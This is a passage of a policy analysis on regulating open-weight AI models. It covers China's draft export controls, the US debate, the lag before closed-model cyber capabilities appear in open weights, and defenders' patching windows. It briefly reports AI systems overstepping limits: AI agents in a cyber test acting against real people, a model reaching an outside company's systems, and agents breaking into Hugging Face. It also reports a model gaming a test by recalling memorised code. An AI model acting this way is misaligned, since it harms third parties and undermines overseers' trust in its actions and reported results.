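If clearance is truly automatic, the controls would at first give Beijing little more than a register of releases, but officials could later start refusing applications. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks the draft shows that Beijing can cut off the supply but isn't yet doing so. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

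The public consultation closed on 15 November. Two days later, Ding and Anderson still described the proposal as a draft. A duty to register exports of the listed technologies took effect on 16 October and lasts until the revised list comes into force.

### How Chinese developers have responded

The draft would ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. After it appeared, Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest large model, and Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came with reduced cyber abilities. The proposed ban gave these developers a clear reason to remove such abilities before publishing.

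The timing doesn't prove that the draft caused these changes. Alibaba can earn more from subscriptions if nobody else can run its best model. Z.ai carried out security reviews before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at a Hong Kong event in November that models' cyber abilities would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". The July meetings may also have influenced companies before officials published anything.

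The draft exempts public technology, which, as ChinaTalk points out, gives companies a reason to release large models before the rules become final. The draft could therefore increase such releases for a time.

Beijing also has reasons to keep permitting releases. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that open weights bring Chinese companies users and investors abroad, and let others supply the computing power to run Chinese models, which matters when chips are scarce at home. He concludes that officials could have stopped the releases of V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, and evidently did not consider the risk unacceptable. Cheung and Wang expect a tiered system in which basic models are released freely, frontier models undergo security reviews, and the most sensitive models are restricted to domestic use.

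### The American dispute over Chinese models

American politicians first targeted distillation. An April House bill against the practice would have the government consider sanctions through the Commerce Department's blacklist and a 1977 emergency economic powers law, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

The argument intensified after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that distil American models, and China warned it would retaliate. On 24 July, technology leaders including Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella signed an open letter published by Nvidia. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) defended open models as a shared foundation for innovation and opposed early restrictions. OpenAI supported the campaign. Nvidia has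 a commercial interest in the campaign because anyone who runs an open model needs chips.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights but wanted mandatory safety tests for both open and closed models (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). Anthropic (2026) also argued that the danger of an authoritarian state using AI for war or repression doesn't depend on open release, since such a state could train a model in secret. This argument supports chip controls, and it would still hold if Chinese companies stopped publishing weights.

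By August, the administration had apparently excluded open-weight models from its voluntary safety reviews. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects that this makes little sense for a company that releases both closed and open-weight models. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached an outside company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Version 1.2 would therefore receive less scrutiny than 1.1, even though Meta couldn't withdraw it once the weights were published.

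In September, Congress advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and require regular public notices about the risks of models from foreign adversaries. The bill relies on competition and warnings instead of a general ban, and existing restrictions, such as those on government devices, are also much narrower than a general ban. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a commentary in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, calls this a double standard.

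In November, House Republicans on the homeland security and China committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Its recommendations included chip controls, action against distillation and support for American alternatives. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, considers support for American alternatives the best of these ideas and finds the report vague about specific security risks. The report's examples show why companies might resist a ban. Anysphere built a coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Airbnb said open weights gave it "full flexibility" that closed models lacked.

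*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from the Manhattan Institute, a research institute in New York, proposes a way to increase the supply of American models. Laboratories would receive protection from competition law when they cooperated on security. In return, they would publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. The models would have to be good enough to attract users but weak enough to publish safely, and the plan's advocates admit that this range may be narrow.

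Congress hasn't settled on an approach. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of both houses in November and that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the proposed FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one.

### Where could a government intervene?

| Point of control | What a government could require | How people could avoid it | Main cost |
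|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests or a licence before publication | Publish from another country, or use another developer's model | Delays useful releases |
| Hosting site | Removal of the weights | Use a foreign site, direct file sharing or an existing copy | Researchers lose easy access |
| Cloud provider | Refusal to run a banned model | Rent abroad, buy hardware or disguise the model | Monitoring of private computing |
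| User | A ban on use or possession | Run a private copy or an altered version | Legitimate users lose a cheap tool |

Governments can restrict models most effectively through the developer, which can change or withhold a model before copies exist. But each government can directly regulate only its own developers. If the United States stopped every American release, V4-Pro and K3 would still be available. If China also restricted its developers, very few models near the frontier would remain open, though laboratories in other countries could catch up later. Restrictions on developers therefore work best when the main AI countries agree on what is too dangerous to publish.

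The US could ban Hugging Face, an American company, from hosting a model, which would remove the simplest way to get it. But V4-Pro's files take about two hours to download over a one-gigabit connection, so a ban announced a week after release would come too late to stop determined people from storing copies.

Cloud providers have more influence over the largest models, because few people own eight high-end chips. MacCarthy emphasises that Amazon, Google and Microsoft are subject to American law. A company that runs a model for customers knows which model it is and can see the requests, so a regulator could easily make it stop. A company that only rents out chips may see little more than an encrypted program running. To enforce a ban, it would have to inspect customers' private work, and customers could disguise the model by renaming it or altering its weights.

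Instead of a ban, governments could make hosting companies legally liable for foreseeable harm, which would give the companies a reason to check customers and filter dangerous requests. But small hosts might simply stop offering open models, and attackers could still use a foreign host or rent chips and run the models themselves. Smaller models are also harder to control this way, because more people can run them on their own hardware.

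A ban on using Chinese models would affect businesses most, since auditors, insurers and customers can ask what software they use. The ban would have to define a Chinese model, which is difficult once companies have built on one. Rakuten AI 3.0 was Japan's largest model at its launch in March 2026. People then examined its configuration files and found that it was based on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. A government would have to decide whether such a model was still Chinese after further training in Japan.

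Critics say a ban would stop only legitimate users, because criminals abroad would download the weights anyway. MacCarthy replies that gun laws reduce harm even though they too fail to stop every criminal. A ban would make the models less attractive to ordinary companies and harder for casual wrongdoers to find.

How well an American ban on downloads would work depends on the attacker. It could stop someone with little skill or money who relies on a well-known website. It would do almost nothing to stop a group like Vapor Panda, which operates outside American jurisdiction and may already have had its own hardware. Much of the documented misuse for cyberattacks comes from foreign groups, so a ban would have little effect on these attacks. It could do more to stop a novice who wanted help with a biological weapon, although there is no public evidence on how many people it would deter.

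In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) likewise argues that controls can still help after a model's weights are published, but only if applied at the right points. The most practical points are companies that host models for others. Officials can identify these companies, and the companies can add filters and account rules without preventing everyone else from studying the weights.

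### The free-speech objection

The US Constitution may limit the government's power to require a license for releasing model weights, even where enforcement is practical. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require government permission before publication.

The closest precedent concerns encryption, which the United States once controlled much as it controls weapons. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued because export rules required a licence to publish his encryption code. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999 and treated source code as a form of expression. The court then withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the courts settled the question. Hoefer, however, concludes from that period that the government can apply export controls to code even though code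 has no physical form.

Model weights are a harder case for free-speech protection than source code. Programmers write code partly for other people to read, while weights are billions of numbers produced by training, and no one can read them as an argument. Supporters of protection can argue that researchers learn from weights and that publishing them communicates scientific results. Opponents can reply that a law aimed at what a model does, such as helping with hacking, isn't aimed at its developer's ideas.

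In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections anyway. These could follow the Supreme Court's 1965 ruling on film censorship, which required quick decisions, prompt court review and that the government prove its case. A licence that officials could delay indefinitely would be much easier to challenge than one with a deadline and published criteria.

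This objection would be weak coming from DeepSeek because it is a foreign company publishing from China. But American users and hosting companies could still argue that a ban violated their right to receive or republish the weights.

### Does restriction send users elsewhere?

Many opponents of restriction argue that customers who lose access to one model will turn to another that is less safe or under foreign control. The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* says blocking legitimate foreign customers would send them to competitors. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues similarly about American rules that penalise open models, and R Street's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting one supplier controls a capability at all or only determines who can use it easily.

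Competitors used the Fable shutdown to make this argument to customers. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Even the American defence contractor Palantir encouraged customers to use open weights to "control their fate". Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported that Saif Khan, speaking at a CNAS event that month, expected much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least marginally.

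These statements show that the directive worried customers, but not how many changed models. Rogin and Frankel's *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* reports that Chinese models' share of the tokens processed by OpenRouter, a service that sends requests to many models, nearly tripled between January and August, to almost 60%. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks in the middle of that period. Price is at least as good an explanation for the increase, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's data also leave out companies that buy directly from a developer or run models on their own computers.

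The argument against restricting a model is strongest when an equally capable substitute is easy to get, because a ban would then mostly inconvenience the model's users. Restricting a model that is well ahead of the others could still delay the spread of its abilities, because users would have no equivalent to switch to.

Users who switch to Chinese weights also replace one dependence with another. They can keep the models they have already downloaded, whatever either government decides, but under China's draft rules they could need the Chinese government's permission to receive new ones.

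## How long do governments have before a new capability is public?

Governments have recently had about four to seven months between a closed model showing a new cyberattack capability and an open-weight model matching it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated attack for the first time in April 2026. An open-weight model did the same less than four months later, though less reliably. Four to seven months is long enough to repair many software flaws, but not to pass most laws or replace old equipment.

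### Turning the lag into a date

A simple forecast has three parts:

public date = date a closed model first shows the capability + lag + delay from withheld weights

The first date depends on someone testing the closed model and publishing the result. The lag comes from past comparisons, so using it assumes the next capability will spread about as fast as earlier ones did. UK AISI warns against assuming this for jumps as large as Mythos Preview's.

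The delay depends on what developers decide. Suppose a new open-weight model with the capability is ready every d months, and its developer publishes the weights with probability p. The average extra wait is then:

delay = d × (1 − p) ÷ p

DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot released four leading open-weight models between April and August 2026, so the average gap between such models, d, was between one and two months. If the gap is two months, the extra wait for a published model is two weeks when developers publish 80% of such models, two months when they publish half, and eight months when they publish 20%. These figures assume that each developer decides independently whether to publish, but a government ban would stop many of them at once.

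### Scoring the forecast for Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed The Last Ones, the institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. The network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result therefore shows that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has initial access.

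Adding four to seven months gives a date between 7 August and 7 November. In June, Andrew Strait, a senior UK AISI official, made a similar estimate, saying that open models might be only five to seven months behind (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*).

Whether the forecast was right depends on what counts as matching Mythos Preview.

| Measure | Mythos Preview | Open-weight model | Time after 7 April |
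|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the 32 steps at least once | 3 of 10 attempts | Kimi K3, 1 of 10 | Less than 4 months |
| Average progress through the 32 steps | 22 steps | Kimi K3, 17 steps | Not matched by K3 |
| Building working exploits for Chrome flaws | 56 of 410 attempts | GLM-5.3, 50 of 410 | 4 to 5 months |

Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights by 27 July, 111 days after the Mythos announcement, and TechInformed confirms that it later did so. By the loosest measure, the capability became public slightly earlier than forecast. But one success in ten attempts is weak evidence. A model with a true success rate of 30% would have one success or none in about 15% of ten-attempt tests, so the completions alone can't show that K3 was worse than Mythos Preview. The average number of steps is more informative, and by that measure K3 was close to Opus 4.6, which was five months older.

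The clearest evidence on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August, comes from other tests. The exploit figures in the table are Anthropic's, as reported in Kumari (2026), *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Anthropic sells closed models and has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. But the US government also considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

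Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest a longer lag. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks at least once. Among closed models, Irregular had first seen this pattern with GPT-5.2, which was eight months older. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) also reports that when GLM-5.3 was tested separately on finding flaws in open-source code, it drew on remembered code in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. It may therefore do worse on software it has never seen, though Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models.

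The forecast was about right for exploit building and slightly late for a first complete attack. No result described here shows an open-weight model completing the 32 steps as reliably as Mythos Preview did.

### How the date changes with the assumptions

| Assumed lag | Basis | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 | 7 July 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months | UK AISI's cyber tests | 7 August to 7 November 2026 |
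| 8 months | CAISI's estimate for V4-Pro | 7 December 2026 |
| 12 months | Upper end of an older estimate cited by Zhang | 7 April 2027 |

Anyone who learns of a model while only its developer has it gets more time before the capability is public. The public date stays the same, because researchers measure the lag between releases. For example, OpenAI paused some internal work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 because of its possible cyber capabilities, and began releasing the model in September. Officials who knew about it in August had at least several weeks more than the public to prepare.

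If China's leading developers had stopped publishing models before July, the Mythos forecast would have depended on developers elsewhere. Nobody has measured how far those developers lag on the 32-step attack, but a one-year lag would have moved the forecast date to April 2027. Stopping now can't withdraw K3 or GLM-5.3, but it could delay the next capability. Chinese developers can also delay it while still publishing, by removing cyber skills from their models before release, as Ding and Anderson report that Tencent and Moonshot have done.

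A capability can also spread without any new weights. The consulting firm Booz Allen ranked 18 models for cyberattacks, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, 67 points behind Mythos. With a hacking harness, Sonnet 5 performed about as well as Mythos, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen hasn't tested open-weight models with a similar harness. If they gain as much, people could reach a new level of capability with weights they downloaded months earlier.

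Tests by the company Vals also suggest that an open model can come close to a restricted one when given detailed instructions. A DeepSeek model completed an average of 73% of tasks in two simulated networks, while Daybreak, an OpenAI cyber model available only to trusted partners, completed 81%. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* puts the cost of an attack at $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6-Sol.

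### The next capability

UK AISI has since built a harder range called Zero Energy, a simulated research company with well-protected systems and no deliberately planted attack path. On 1 December 2026 it announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken control of the research network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

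If the same lag of four to seven months applies after GPT-6 Astra's release in September, an open-weight model will have this capability between January and April 2027. Counting from UK AISI's announcement would wrongly move the forecast to between April and July. The public therefore learned of the capability about three months into the lag.

This forecast is less certain than the one for Mythos Preview, partly because Chinese developers have become more cautious about releasing cyber capabilities. The test also favoured the attacker in some ways. It had no human defenders, and a mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems more easily than UK AISI intended.

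### Delay or prevention?

Helen Toner of Georgetown University calls the time before a frontier capability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". She argues that governments should use it to prepare, because falling costs make it unrealistic to stop a capability from spreading for long. On this view, restricting a closed model is worthwhile even if an equivalent will soon be public, provided that defenders use the delay well. UK AISI makes a similar case for cyber defence, describing the lag as "preparation time" for organisations with access to the best closed models.

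Some critics think developers can still withhold the most dangerous capabilities. Papadatos, quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can protect against millions more, a claim Papadatos calls overstated. Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July.

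Prevention is most plausible when only a few developers can build the capability and they can leave it out without making the rest of the model worse. Biology meets these conditions better than hacking does, because filtering the training data is more promising for biology. Zhang notes that government bodies recognise restricting open release as one of the strongest safeguards, but that no clear mechanism exists for deciding when to use it.

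Even an agreement among all of today's leading developers might not restrict a capability permanently. Suppose it covered every developer able to spend $1 billion on training, and the capability initially cost that much. If the cost fell tenfold a year, a developer with $10 million could afford it after two years. If it fell threefold a year, that would take a little over four. Such an agreement would delay the capability's spread by years instead of months, but preventing it permanently would require rules that also bound smaller developers, or a capability that depended on data they couldn't get.

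### Can defenders repair software in time?

After April, Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, a paper by Anthropic employees (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In September, the paper reported that models with similar abilities "have now arrived". The defenders therefore had a head start of about four months on GLM-5.3's users.

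Z.ai gave vetted security partners a much shorter period of early access, two weeks, before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports the company's claim that the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities, some about 40 years old, in 269 software projects. Two weeks is enough to warn a project's maintainers, but rarely enough for them to fix a complicated flaw and get the new version to their users.

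Finding a software flaw protects users only after someone writes a patch and they install it. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* for 2024 found that, once patches were available, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the critical flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities under active attack. About 8% were still unfixed after a year. These figures predate current AI tools, which may speed up repairs.

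Suppose defenders find a flaw on the first day of the window and the software's maker needs 90 days to release a patch. At the pace Verizon measured, half of the affected systems would be safe after 145 days, or nearly five months. That is within the seven-month lag but longer than the four-month one. If defenders found the flaw two months into the window, half the systems would not be safe until almost seven months after the window opened, and many of the rest would still be exposed when an open-weight model arrived.

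Patching is also more urgent once capable open-weight models are available, because disclosing a flaw helps attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two browser flaws, and the model combined them into a working exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours of computation, 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40. An organisation that waits 55 days to install a patch therefore gives attackers plenty of time to build an exploit from the published details.

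### DNA screening and incident reporting

In biology, the most useful preparation may be to make dangerous materials harder to obtain. Before shipping an order, a company that makes custom DNA can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and check who the customer is. This doesn't cause a long delay. But every company has to screen, because a buyer needs only one that doesn't, and getting them all to do it takes much longer.

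A government that already has the legal power can act within the window. The US rule on rented chips gave existing suppliers 90 days to get a licence, and a screening rule could follow a similar schedule. New legislation is slower. The EU's AI Act took more than three years from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, at least five times the longest lag in UK AISI's range. Officials would therefore have to set up screening before they knew which model made it necessary.

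Incident reporting can start sooner, and it helps governments learn how much time they have left before a capability is public. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes how its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026. AI agents in a cyber test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Publishing such a case lets other testers look for the same behaviour. If developers also had to report dangerous capabilities when they first found them internally, governments could start preparing before a product launch.

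### When the window is too short

Some defences take years to put in place, however much warning a government gets. A hospital may depend on old equipment that its maker no longer patches, and replacing it takes money and staff as well as time. A few extra months help the hospital only if it can do something quicker, such as disconnecting the equipment from the internet. Vaccine factories and disease surveillance also take years to build, so governments would find it much harder to adapt to a short lag in biology.

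More time also helps little if a capability always favours attackers. Defenders might repair thousands of flaws in that time and still lose to an attacker who finds one they missed. This is less of a problem if repairs are permanent and serious flaws are limited in number, because repairs made during early access then leave attackers fewer flaws to find. The problem is worse if AI tools also help programmers write new software faster than anyone can check it.

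Windows can also overlap. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by then K3 and GLM-5.3 were public. If major advances keep coming every five months and each takes a year to prepare for, defenders will be working on two or three at once, so they would do better to invest in protections that work against many kinds of attack. For weakly defended organisations, AISI recommends regular updates, strict access controls, secure settings and detailed logs, all of which these organisations can adopt before the next model appears.
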